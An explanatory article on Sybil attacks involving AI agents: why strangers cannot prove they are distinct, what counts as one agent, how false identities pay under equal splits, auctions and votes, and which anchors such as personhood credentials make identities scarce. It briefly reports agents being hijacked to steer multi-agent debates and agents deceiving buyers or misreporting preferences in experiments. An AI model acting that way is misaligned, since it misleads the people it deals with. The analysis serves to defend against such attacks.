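# Sybil resistance for AI agents: giving each agent one identity and establishing who did the work

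## What a Sybil attack is, and what counts as one agent

In a Sybil attack, one party uses several identities to pose as many parties and gain influence or resources. An identity is whatever a system uses to recognize a participant when it counts, pays or rates them, such as an account name or a cryptographic key. Any system that treats each identity as a separate party without checking that it is one is open to the attack. Online polls, review sites and file-sharing networks had this problem long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is software that combines an AI model with instructions, tools and memory, and in which the model plans and takes actions towards a goal. AI agents have made Sybil attacks much easier to carry out.

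Suppose a registry gives away 1,000 hours of computing time a month, divided equally among its registered agents. Ten operators (the people or organisations that run agents and control their keys) register one agent each, and each gets 100 hours. Then one operator registers 90 more. There are now 100 agents with 10 hours each, so that operator gets 910 hours and the other nine get 10 each. The operator did this without breaking into anything or forging a document. If the registry also puts its rules to a vote, the same operator has 91 of the 100 votes. If it publishes ratings, 90 of the operator's agents can praise the remaining one.

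Douceur introduced the name in 2002 in *The Sybil Attack*, a workshop paper on peer-to-peer networks, and credited his Microsoft Research colleague Brian Zill with suggesting it. The name alludes to Flora Rheta Schreiber's book *Sybil* (1973), about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

### Keys, signatures and addresses

Many open systems identify a participant only by a pair of keys, which are long numbers generated together. The holder publishes the public key, keeps the private key secret, and uses the private key to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature fits its message, and a valid signature shows that the signer controlled the private key. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and an address on it works like an account number. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary account on the Ethereum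 blockchain has a single private key, and its holder must sign every transaction. The paper's formal model of an agent on a blockchain also starts from an address, which serves as the agent's identifier, and a set of keys.

Nothing in this system limits how many identities one party can hold. Generating another key pair is free, as *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) observes, and needs nobody's permission. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) still favour identifiers that an agent's side creates from its own public key, because every platform would have to trust a central registrar, and the registrar would have to keep up with software that people copy and retire very quickly. Self-made identifiers guarantee that no two holders share a name, but they don't stop one holder from having many names, so Ramil and colleagues also require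 a link from each agent to a responsible human.

### Why strangers cannot prove that they are distinct

Douceur considered networks in which many computers store files or do calculations for one another. These networks rely on redundancy for protection. They keep a file on several machines so that one dishonest machine cannot destroy it, or split a confidential task among several so that none sees the whole. This protection fails if the machines are actually one machine using several names.

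Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, which are all that a remote party can see. Someone who wants to know whether two identities belong to two entities can rely on a trusted agency, their own tests, or other participants who vouch for the identities. Without a trusted agency, only testing and vouching remain.

Two identities can directly show that they are distinct only by performing a task that one entity could not perform alone, so a test has to use up something scarce. The tester can demand replies within a short interval, which uses up bandwidth. It can send each identity a large block of unique, incompressible data and later ask for excerpts, which uses up storage. Or it can ask each identity to find text that, when joined to a random value the tester chose, produces a hash ending in n zero bits. A hash is a short digest of data that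 nobody can predict without computing it. Every extra zero doubles the expected work of finding an answer, while checking one requires computing only one hash.

These tests, however, measure resources. Let ρ be the ratio of the attacker's resources to those of the weakest participant the system will admit. The test must be easy enough for the weakest participant to pass, so the attacker can pass it ρ times (rounded down) and present that many identities. For example, a party with fifty times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as fifty members. Making the puzzle harder doesn't help, because it shuts out the weakest members first.

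This is still the favourable case, because it assumes that every identity is tested at the same moment. If the tester examines one newcomer on Monday and another on Tuesday, a single machine can pass both times, and it can repeat this without limit. With storage, the tester can eventually catch the attacker by continuing to ask for excerpts, but honest members then have to give up most of their disks to test data for as long as they belong.

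Vouching makes the problem worse. Suppose the system accepts any newcomer that q existing members vouch for. An attacker who has got q identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If the honest members do not coordinate the times of their tests, even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest honest member can get many identities accepted. It presents one identity to one group of q members, then uses the same resources to present a different identity to the next group. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, it ends up with 100 accepted identities. A network designed to work with up to a third of its identities dishonest would then work only if no more than one party in 300 were dishonest.

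Douceur concludes that without a central authority, participants can tell identities apart only if they all have nearly equal resources, they all test each other at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants in the system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

The proofs are short and leave little to dispute, but they rule out less than it may seem. They don't show that a Sybil attack always benefits the attacker, and a system whose rules give nothing extra for extra identities could ignore the problem. They also don't require any particular kind of authority. Douceur noticed that some networks that seemed to manage without an authority in fact relied on one. For example, a storage system that named machines by their internet addresses depended on the body that allocates those addresses, and a proposed change to the addressing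 scheme threatened to undo that protection. His argument also implies that an issuer helps only if it checks that each party gets one identity, because an issuer that certifies any key it receives does not limit how many identities a party can hold.

### What changes when the participants are agents

Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath that, some claim, only time and energy limit how many personas a person can create online. Those are real limits for a human attacker, who has to write in fifty voices and remember who said what, or hire help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, draws a comparison with online shops, where outsourced teams post fake product reviews. Those teams have to be paid, and any member may expose the scheme.

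An attacker who copies an agent doesn't need to recruit accomplices, and the copies won't reveal the attack unless someone gives them a reason to. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of another agent identity near zero, since an attacker can start thousands with a program. It adds that making newcomers wait before they gain influence is a weak barrier against a patient attacker. The copies can all wait at the same time. They can also hold a thousand conversations at once, each with its own memory and plausible work history, which one person alone with a thousand accounts could not do.

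Running agents in parallel also matters for Douceur's tests. His one safeguard against an unlimited number of identities was to examine them all at the same time. An operator can now rent a thousand servers for the hour of the examination, so the ratio ρ depends on what the operator can pay rather than on what it owns. Running a capable model still costs money, and an operator who wanted every false identity to do serious work all day would notice the expense. But a vote or a favourable review takes very little work, and most of the identities can sit idle until they are needed.

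Each identity used in a Sybil attack may be valid. In the threat model of Ramil and colleagues, the attacker registers valid identifiers, copies models at negligible cost, and commands a "Sybil swarm" of individually valid agents. Inspecting the agents one at a time does not reveal the attack, because the deception is that they appear independent when one attacker controls them all.

### Four things that an identity can name

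Counting agents requires first deciding what counts as one. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four levels at which agent software can have an identity: the model, the configured agent, the running instance (which they call the "workload") and the delegated authority. They warn that confusing these levels leads to solutions that do not fit the problem.

A translation firm that sells its services on an online marketplace might license one model and use it to set up three agents, for contracts, medical records and proofreading, each with its own instructions and tools. On a busy afternoon, the firm might run 40 copies of these agents at once for 12 clients, each of whom has authorised its software to open certain files.

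| Level | What the identity names | Typical record | How long it lasts | Count for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights (the numbers that training produced) and the architecture | A model card, or a hash of the weights | Until someone retrains the model | 1 |
| Configured agent | Instructions, persona, access to tools | An agent card, or a hash of the instructions | A session or a task | 3 |
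| Running instance | One process on one machine | A short-lived certificate | As long as the process runs | 40 |
| Delegated authority | Permission from a person or organisation | A signed token | As long as the permission | 12 |

All four numbers are correct, but none of them is the number of operators, which is one. Reid and colleagues would count 40, because they treat each running instance as an agent with its own context. A buyer who wants to know whether the firm's contract translator is good needs a rating for the configured agent, and would learn little from separate ratings for 40 short-lived copies. The marketplace's engineers do want to count all 40, because they are concerned with load. Counting models would be useless for either purpose, because a rival firm that licensed the same model would have the same identity.

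Each level has its own weakness as evidence. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a model card is a disclosure with no cryptographic tie to whatever is running. An agent's configuration can change at any time, and outsiders may be able to insert their own instructions. Most identity-related vulnerabilities arise at this level. A certificate for a running instance authenticates the process but gives no assurance about what it will do next. Anyone with the weights can run many copies, so enforcing that an instance is unique requires tying it to hardware.

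Delegated authority differs somewhat from the other three levels because a model, an agent or an instance can each carry it. It is also the level that identifies a principal outside the software, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, who has legal standing and can be held accountable. That makes it the most useful of the four for counting parties. But agents hand tasks on to other agents, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of permissions through several handovers.

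### Many agents under one operator

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that its agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, put the number of agents at around 950. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, gave the exact figure as 949, but of "agent sessions", and described how the search ran. Anthropic's team wrote one research brief, which asked for new systems of a certain kind of enzyme in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task one agent planned and did the work and a second agent reviewed it, and agents opened further tasks as they went along. After 21.5 hours without human input they had scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and filed 19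 reports for people to read. In Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) the company states that its scientists gave only high-level direction. (The credit for the find has since come into dispute, in a controversy that Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported.)

The count of 949 sessions is not misleading, because Anthropic said that the agents were its own. It describes how the company divided up a job. If Anthropic had entered the same sessions in a public database as 949 independent confirmations of the enzyme, it would have committed a Sybil attack, because the false claim of independence would have misled people about how much evidence there was. The reviewing agents may be useful for catching slips, but they used the same model and had the same operator, so their approval is weaker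 evidence than a second laboratory's.

A system can also make the opposite mistake and count many parties as one. A company that runs shopping agents for 10,000 customers is one operator, but its agents act for 10,000 principals with different budgets and wishes. If a shop allows one discount per customer and treats all those agents as a single party, it wrongly denies the discount to 9,999 people. Limiting each operator to one agent is therefore a poor general rule. A system needs to track which agents share an operator and which share a principal, and then use whichever relation matters for the benefit it is handing out.

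### Three settings

How hard it is to find that out depends on who governs the place where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum shared governance that binds any two agents in them.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. An insurer whose agents pass claims along an internal pipeline can know how many agents there are because it started them all. It can still make mistakes, for example by treating five instances of one agent as five independent opinions, but nobody gains at anyone else's expense.

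In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on or a platform has set. This arrangement can include the kind of identity issuer that Douceur argues is needed, because the rules can require members to declare which agents are theirs.

In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no governing body, and strangers distrust each other by default. No one has the authority to issue identities to everyone. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to others, and people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer.

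Reid and colleagues place the Sybil attack in the open setting and illustrate it with a reputation system. An agent registers four identities, A, B, C and D, and has the first three report good dealings with D, so that D appears well reviewed to a stranger looking for a business partner. If the registry ties every identity to a verified principal, it can trace the three endorsements to D's owner and disregard them.

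The placement is right for the clear cases, but the boundary with the federated setting is less firm than the scheme suggests. Reid and colleagues write that good design could guarantee the identity infrastructure in the more governed settings, but that design may be missing. A marketplace may bind all its users to detailed terms and still open an account for anyone with an email address. It then has common rules and a central operator but is nearly as exposed as the open internet, because nobody checks whether two applicants are the same. An organisation can also leave the first setting almost without noticing, as when its coding agent starts calling outside services that no one has vetted.

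Verifying each agent's principal also does not catch an attacker who takes over other people's agents. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Cui and Du on debates between agents, in which a minority controlled by the attacker steered the other agents towards a conclusion the attacker had chosen. A registry would correctly list different owners for the hijacked agents, even though one party controlled them all.

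### Two separate questions

Reid and colleagues report that researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. This comparison helps show how many parties there are, but not who did the work. A given post may have come from an agent or from a person typing under an agent's name, and if an agent wrote it, the comparison doesn't show which model was used.

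Establishing who runs an account and establishing who did the work require different evidence. A marketplace can verify that one registered company runs an account without knowing whether the translation it delivered came from an employee, the model the company advertises, or a cheaper model accessed through someone else's service. A buyer can have proof that a particular model wrote each of a hundred reviews without knowing whether one customer or a hundred asked for them.

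## Working out what an extra identity gains, and choosing rules that remove the gain

An operator who can open a thousand accounts has reason to do so only if they bring in more than they cost. Whoever runs a market or registry can work out that gain from its rules before deciding how strictly to check participants' identities. If an extra identity is profitable, changing the rules can often reduce the gain, though this usually leaves honest participants somewhat worse off.

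### What one more identity earns under an equal split

Suppose again that a registry splits computing time equally among its identities, this time 1,000 hours a day on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), and that an hour is worth $2. Ninety-nine honest agents hold one identity each. An attacker with k identities gets 1000k/(99 + k) hours a day. With one identity, it gets 10 hours, worth $20. With a hundred, it gets about 503 hours, worth about $1,005, and each honest agent's share falls to about 5 hours.

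Now let every identity cost its holder c dollars a day. The attacker's daily profit is

2000k/(99 + k) − ck

Each extra identity adds less than the one before, because more of the hours it collects are taken from the attacker's other identities. Profit peaks when the next identity earns exactly what it costs, which happens when (99 + k)² = 198,000/c. If each identity costs $5 a day, 99 + k is about 199, so the attacker does best with 100 identities, making a profit of $505 a day compared with $15 for a single identity.

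To prevent the attack altogether, the price of an identity has to exceed what a second one earns the attacker. Going from one identity to two raises the attacker's allotment from 10 hours to 2000/101, or 19.8. The extra 9.8 hours are worth about $19.60, so above that price the attacker does best with one identity. But honest agents pay the same price, out of a share worth $20. In the table below, the attacker always picks the most profitable number of identities.

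| Cost per identity per day | Attacker's identities | Attacker's hours | Attacker's profit | Hours per honest agent | Honest agent's gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 346 | 778 | $1,209 | 2.2 | $3.49 |
| $5 | 100 | 503 | $505 | 5.0 | $5.05 |
| $10 | 42 | 298 | $176 | 7.1 | $4.18 |
| $15 | 16 | 139 | $38 | 8.7 | $2.39 |
| $19.61 | 1 | 10 | $0.39 | 10.0 | $0.39 |

A fee that stops the attack leaves honest agents with almost nothing. They do best with a fee of about $5, which still lets an attacker take half the pool and leaves them only a quarter of what they would have had with no attacker and no fee. A larger registry has the same problem. With n honest agents, a second identity is worth n/(n + 2) of an honest agent's share, which approaches the whole share as n grows. The registry also cannot return the fees in equal amounts per identity, because the attacker would recover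 exactly what it had paid. Charging more for a second identity than for a first would help, but the registry would have to know which identities were second ones.

A one-off charge deters splitting less than a daily charge of the same size, because it is spread over the identity's lifetime. If an identity costs $5 once and lasts 30 days, it costs 17 cents a day. The attacker then does best with 991 identities, which get 91% of the hours. These calculations assume a single attacker. If all 100 operators could split, and each chose its best number given what the others did, then at $5 a day per identity each would hold about four. Each operator would be back to about 10 hours and would spend nearly all the value of those hours on fees.

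An attacker gains only if it can use or resell what it collects. An operator with work for only 30 hours gains nothing from the other 473 unless it can resell them. A rule against resale therefore lowers the value of an extra identity, if the registry can enforce it.

A false identity may also earn less than an equal share when others can choose whom to deal with. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated 50 rounds of a used-car market in which language models played twelve sellers and twelve buyers. The experimenters had one operator run several of the sellers and describe poor cars as good ones. Whenever an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8. With 3 of the 12 identities, the operator took less than 5% of the revenue, and with 9 it took 10 to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. On average, an honest seller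 therefore earned at least six times as much as a false one.

The damage went beyond the attacker's takings, since buyers made about 6 bids a round with nine false identities, compared with about 10 with three. The experiment had only three runs per setting, and the bad cars could alert buyers to the attack. Each buyer saw only a random sample of listings, so an operator might have done much better by selling sound cars under nine names to fill more of that sample, but Karten and colleagues did not test that.

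### Bidding under several names

Selling the hours at a fixed price per hour removes the gain completely, because a buyer pays the same per hour under ten names as under one. Auctions are less safe, especially when bidders can make offers for combinations of goods.

The standard design for such sales is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) pricing. Each bidder states how much it values each combination of goods. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value and charges each winner for the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the value they would have obtained without it minus the value they obtain with it. If each bidder has only one identity, none can gain by misstating a value.

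Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that a second name breaks this guarantee. Suppose a bidder values each of two goods at 6, and a rival offers 8 for the pair and nothing for either alone. Under one name, the bidder offers 12 for the pair, wins, and pays 8, the value the rival would have obtained had the bidder not taken part.

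Now the bidder enters under two names, each offering 6 for one good, and together they still beat the rival. If one name were absent, the best use of the goods would be to give both to the rival, for a value of 8. With that name present, the other participants get a value of 6, all of it through the bidder's other name, which the auctioneer treats as a separate participant. Each name is therefore charged 8 − 6 = 2, and the bidder gets both goods for 4 instead of 8.

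In this example only the seller loses, since the goods still go to the party that values them most. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives a case where the goods go to a bidder who values them less. Alice values a pair of items at $80 and Bob values it at $100. Alice enters under two names and claims that each item alone is worth $80. She wins both and pays $20 for each.

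They also describe a bidder who abandons a name after the sale. One participant offers $100 for A and B together, another offers $40 for A, and a third wants only B, which it values at $20. If the third participant bids honestly, it loses. Instead, it offers $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another, and both names win. The name that won A owes $40, and the participant abandons it without paying. The name that won B owes nothing, so the participant gets B for free. An auctioneer can block this trick by taking payment, or a deposit, before deciding who has won.

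*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) includes an example in which extra names hurt the bidder. The same happens in the first example if the rival would instead pay 5 for either good but only 6 for both. The bidder then pays 6 under one name but 10 under two, 5 for each good, because each name keeps the rival from a good that the rival could have used on its own.

Whether VCG pricing is safe from false names depends on whether goods are worth more together than apart. Yokoo and colleagues proved that it is safe if having more bidders already present never increases the total value a newcomer adds. An auction of identical units meets this condition if no bidder values an extra unit more than the one before. GPU-hours can fit that description, but not when a customer needs eight processors at the same moment and has no use for seven. The stated values must meet the condition as well as the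 true ones, so an auctioneer who relies on this result should refuse bids in which a later unit is worth more than an earlier one, which excludes the customer who needs all eight.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of combinations of goods can both resist false names and always give the goods to those who value them most. To add numbers to their argument, suppose one bidder offers 10 for good A, another offers 10 for good B, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. The goods should go to the first two bidders, whose offers total 20. The bidder for A would have won with any offer above 2, since 2 + 10 = 12, so an auction that makes honest bidding the best strategy can charge that bidder no more than about 2. The same limit applies to the bidder for B.

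Now suppose one party values each good at 10. It could pose as both of those bidders and get the pair for about 4, so it will split unless the auction offers it the pair for about 4 under a single name. But then a party that values each good at only 4, and the pair at 8, would claim to value each good at 10. It would pay about 4 and take the pair from a rival who values it at 12.

Some auctions resist false names, but they lose some of this value. The simplest sells everything as one lot to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. Bidding under more names can only raise that price, but a buyer who wants one item has to buy them all. Conitzer and Yokoo also describe the Minimal Bundle auction, which gives the highest bidder only the items it wants, then does the same for the next-highest bidder whose items don't overlap with those already sold, and so on. Each winner pays the highest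 competing offer for any set that overlaps with its own. In their example, a bidder who wants A and B pays $70. If it split the bid between two names, it would pay $50 for A and $70 for B, because two names pay both prices, while one name pays only the larger.

How much value such rules lose depends on the bids. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* reviews a bound showing that, under reasonable conditions, no auction of m goods that resists false names can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best attainable value, or one fifth for nine goods. Many actual sales would lose much less than this worst case, but the bound gives an auctioneer good reason to sell identical units instead of combinations where possible.

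### Voting with unlimited identities

Votes are a harder case because voters do not pay for what they win. Under majority rule between two options, anyone who can keep adding identities can win. Conitzer and Yokoo report that the best rule fully immune to this selects an option if everybody votes for it, and otherwise the organiser flips a coin. A lone dissenter gains nothing from a second vote, since the first already forces the coin flip. However, that one dissenter can force a coin flip even if a hundred other voters agree.

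If an extra identity costs something, better rules become possible. Suppose the operator with the most at stake values winning at $1,000. In a tied majority vote, one more vote raises that operator's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, a gain of $500, so an extra identity is well worth buying at $5. Conitzer and Yokoo propose making the chance of winning rise gradually with the lead. If each vote of lead adds half a percentage point, an extra vote is worth at most $5, so an identity that costs slightly more is not worth buying.

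An option then needs a lead of 100 votes to be sure of winning. With a lead of 50, the less popular option still wins one time in four. This may rarely matter among 10,000 voters, but in a registry with 60 members even a unanimous vote would fail one time in five. The organiser also has to know the lowest price anyone can pay for an identity and the largest stake anyone has in the result.

Conitzer and Yokoo's other solution is to check some voters after the count. It requires a form of proof that each party can give for only one identity. If option A beats option B by 60 votes to 40, the organiser asks 41 of A's voters for proof and none of B's. If all 41 provide it, A has more real supporters than B could have. If some don't, the organiser removes their votes and counts again. In general, the organiser must ask for proof from at least two identities in every group that one party could have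 gained from using instead of a single identity.

### Which weightings resist splitting and merging

Dividing hours, counting votes and sharing out a reward all involve giving each identity a weight. In an equal split, every identity has the same weight whatever it contributes, which is why a party gains so much by adding copies. The alternative is to base the weight on something that a party cannot multiply by opening accounts, such as money deposited or computing done. If the amount is x and the resulting weight is f(x), an identity's share of the pool is f(x) divided by the total of all weights.

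An operator who has x + y to contribute can put it all in one identity, for a weight of f(x + y), or divide it between two, for a weight of f(x) + f(y). Nobody else's weight changes, so the operator does better with whichever is larger. It follows that:

- splitting never helps if f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y) for all x and y;
- merging never helps if f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y) for all x and y.

A rule that resists both must satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Then f(2x) is twice f(x), f(3x) is three times f(x), and f(x/2) is half of f(x), so multiplying a contribution by any positive whole number or fraction multiplies its weight by the same amount. Because weights are never negative, a larger contribution cannot have a smaller weight, so the same holds for the irrational multiples in between. The only possible rule is f(x) = cx, with the same constant c for everyone.

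| Weight of an identity | One identity with 100 | A hundred identities with 1 each | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 1 | 100 | Splitting |
| Square root of x | 10 | 100 | Splitting |
| x | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Square of x | 10,000 | 100 | Merging |

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a stronger result for Bitcoin, whose network rewards "miners" for contributing computing power. They allowed a miner's expected reward to depend on everybody's contributions in any way. If the rule pays out the whole reward and does not depend on miners' names, only proportional sharing resists both splitting and merging. The proof compares a miner that has h units of power with h identities that have one unit each. If the miner earned less than the identities' combined reward, it would gain by splitting into them, and if it earned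 more, h separate miners with one unit each would gain by merging.

The theorem holds only if miners care solely about their average reward. Bitcoin is in effect a winner-take-all lottery, and Chen and colleagues showed that if miners dislike risk, no lottery of this kind can resist both splitting and merging. Miners join pools because a pool gives them about the same average income with less variation. Paying each contributor its fraction of every reward restores the result. A registry can do this if it divides up hours, but not if it raffles off a single large job.

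Rules meant to stop Sybil attacks should resist merging as well as splitting. Squared weights would stop splitting, but they would also favour whoever was already largest and encourage the rest to combine. The registry would then have a few real blocs instead of many false parties.

The serious objection to proportional weight is that it gives wealthier parties more influence. A company that puts up 60% of the deposits has 60% of the votes and wins every majority vote. Someone with one modest agent has almost no say, though many registries adopted an equal split to give such people some. Any concession to them brings back part of the gain from splitting into several identities. If every identity gets a small allowance plus a proportional share, each extra identity earns one more allowance. This is acceptable if an allowance is worth less than an identity costs. A ceiling on the weight of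 any one identity has a similar weakness, since a party that reaches it can gain more weight by registering another identity.

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the influence of wealth while still counting how much people care. A voter spends credits on an issue, and v votes cost v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100, so someone who cares strongly can cast more votes, but each extra vote costs more than the last. The number of votes is therefore the square root of the credits spent, and Chen and colleagues give square-root weights as an example of a rule that resists merging but not splitting. A voter with 100 credits gets 10 votes under one name, but can get 100 votes by spreading the credits over a hundred names, one credit each.

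Under quadratic voting, splitting a fixed budget across k names multiplies the votes by the square root of k. A budget of 100 credits gives 10 votes under one name, about 14 under two and 20 under four. The gain is larger if the organiser issues 100 credits to each registered identity, as a scheme meant to give everyone an equal budget would. A hundred names then have 10 votes each, or 1,000 altogether. Quadratic voting can therefore limit the power of money only where something else ensures that each voter has one identity. Proportional voting does not require that assurance, but it does not limit the power of money.

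### Large exchanges, and agents that look for an advantage

*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Abhimanyu Nag, 2025) tests whether the gain from extra identities fades in a large market, where no single participant can move prices much. It analyzes a design for trading bundles of indivisible goods without real money. The exchange computes artificial prices from everyone's stated wants and adds a small random amount to each identity's budget, so that demand changes smoothly. As the number of identities n grows, the most that one identity can gain by lying about its wants shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

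Nag shows that this protection carries over from identities to their owners only if every owner's fraction of the identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. An owner who continues to hold, say, a fifth of them can still move prices, and if a price shift in some direction benefits that owner, lying stays profitable however large the market becomes. Fairness between identities also doesn't guarantee fairness between owners. An allocation can leave one owner with a justified complaint against another even when no identity has a justified complaint against another identity.

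The analysis also gives a cost that is enough to deter an owner with k identities:

cost of k identities ≥ k · K · n^(−1/2 + ε) + (L · L_Z/γ) · (k/n)

The term with K covers what the identities can gain by lying individually, and ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. The term with k/n covers what they can gain by moving prices together. In that term, L is how sensitive an owner's welfare is to prices, L_Z is how sensitive demand is to a change in the mix of participants, and γ is how strongly demand falls as prices rise. If the market quadruples, the gain from individual lies roughly halves for each identity and the gain from moving prices falls to a quarter, so the deterrent can be smaller in a large exchange.

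An exchange cannot yet use this formula to set a fee, because Nag does not estimate the constants. The result also assumes that prices are unique and respond smoothly to changes in demand, and he notes that these conditions will sometimes fail. A cost that satisfies the inequality is enough to deter splitting, but a lower one might also be enough.

All of this theory assumes that participants will find whatever the rules reward. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested whether agents built on language models do. Five agents applied to five others, in the roles of job seekers and companies, students and schools, or parents and nurseries. The applicants were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each applicant had a true order of preference, knew everyone else's, and submitted a ranking that could be true or false. Hoshino and colleagues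 ran every combination of setting and rule 100 times.

Under the Boston rule, named after the city's former school admissions system, each acceptance is final. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find their second choice already full, so they can do better by listing a safer school first. The agents misreported their preferences heavily under this rule, and in the cases the researchers examined more closely, those that misreported often got a better match.

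Under deferred acceptance, a school holds applicants provisionally and can drop one when a better one applies. Applicants therefore lose nothing by trying their favourites first, and ranking schools truthfully is always their best strategy. On the two sets of preferences that could be compared with an earlier human experiment, 95% of the agents' rankings were truthful, against about 55% of the people's. A modified version of deferred acceptance gets applicants better places on the whole but sometimes rewards a false ranking. Under that version, the agents were truthful 87% of the time and people about 70%. Lying under it often left the agents worse off.

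So the agents responded to incentives more reliably than people did, though not perfectly. Under top trading cycles, another rule that makes honesty the best policy, Gemini's rankings were mostly truthful only 70 to 90% of the time. The wording also mattered, since GPT-5.2 misreported more as a job seeker than as a student or parent. Because these experiments tested false preferences and gave every participant exactly one identity, they do not show how readily an agent would open a second account. But they give a market designer reason to assume that some agents will work out when a false name gains them something, and that removing the gain will change what most of them do.

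### Spreading use over thousands of accounts

Many platforms that charge in proportion to use also set rules for each account, such as rate limits, free credits or activity thresholds that trigger a review. A customer can get around these rules by splitting its use across several accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one.

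Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Together, these average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out for a busy customer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the developers had used services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The company said it had linked the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

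These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, made in a post that also argued for export controls on chips, and the company did not publish the underlying records. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported the accusation the next day. His article included no reply from the three developers, though they may have made one. It included sceptical reactions from commentators, who pointed to complaints about how Anthropic had collected its own training data.

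If Anthropic's description is right, the accounts had at least three uses. They gave the developers access to a service that was closed to them, let them send more traffic at once, and hid a pattern that would have been obvious in a single account. Charging per exchange would remove none of these advantages, because each depends on the apparent number of customers rather than how much they buy. Anthropic could apply limits jointly to accounts it has linked, and it said it had built tools to detect coordinated accounts. But no change in price or quota would have removed the advantage of gaining access. To do that, Anthropic has to make accounts harder to obtain, and it said it had tightened its checks on the education, security research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited.

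## Choosing what makes an identity scarce: a person, a company, a device, money or time

An operator can easily create more agents and keys, so a platform that wants to make accounts harder to obtain has to tie each one to an anchor, something scarce outside the software that the operator cannot copy. Evidence that two agents have different owners also has to come from an anchor. The usual candidates are a person, a company, a device, a sum of money and elapsed time.

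Tying each identity to a person, a company, a device, money or time doesn't guarantee uniqueness, because an operator can usually get a second identity at some price. A platform can compare that price with what a second identity earns, which was about $19.60 a day in the previous section's computing registry. It also has to consider what honest participants must reveal and which of them cannot take part.

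### A person

Proof of personhood shows that a person is behind an account and has not already opened another. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a form of it that does not reveal who the person is. A credential is a statement that an issuer signs about the holder of a key. This one certifies only that the holder is a real person who has not already received such a credential from the same issuer.

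For example, a government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. The proposal relies on Adler and colleagues' judgment that AI can't pass for a person in the physical world or break modern cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs an offline step, but it can be a past one, such as the in-person checks someone went through to get a passport. A selfie with a driving licence is weaker evidence, since AI tools can fake the picture and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

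The credential stops double enrolment by giving its holder only one pseudonym at each service, and a different one at every other service. In a typical design, the holder's phone generates a secret number, and the issuer signs a sealed form of it without seeing the number. When the holder joins a service, the phone creates the pseudonym by hashing the secret together with the service's name. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym came from a secret the issuer had signed, without revealing the secret. If the holder tries to join again, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the service can detect the duplicate. The pseudonyms at different services are unrelated numbers, so the services cannot match their records, even with the issuer's help.

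If replacing a lost phone gives its owner a new secret, the owner also gets a new pseudonym with every service, so a banned user could return by pretending to have lost a phone. To prevent this, the issuer has to help people recover their old secret or keep enough information to cancel the old credential and warn services about replacements, which reduces privacy somewhat.

Adler and colleagues limit each person to one credential per issuer, so someone who enrols with three issuers can open three accounts at a service that accepts them all. They chose to allow several issuers because a single issuer would have power over who could take part online.

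### Agents that share one person's quota

World (formerly Worldcoin), a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, applies proof of personhood to agents. A new user installs its app and visits an Orb, a device that scans the iris. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* described the system as comparing each scan with those it already holds, allowing for small differences between scans of the same eye.

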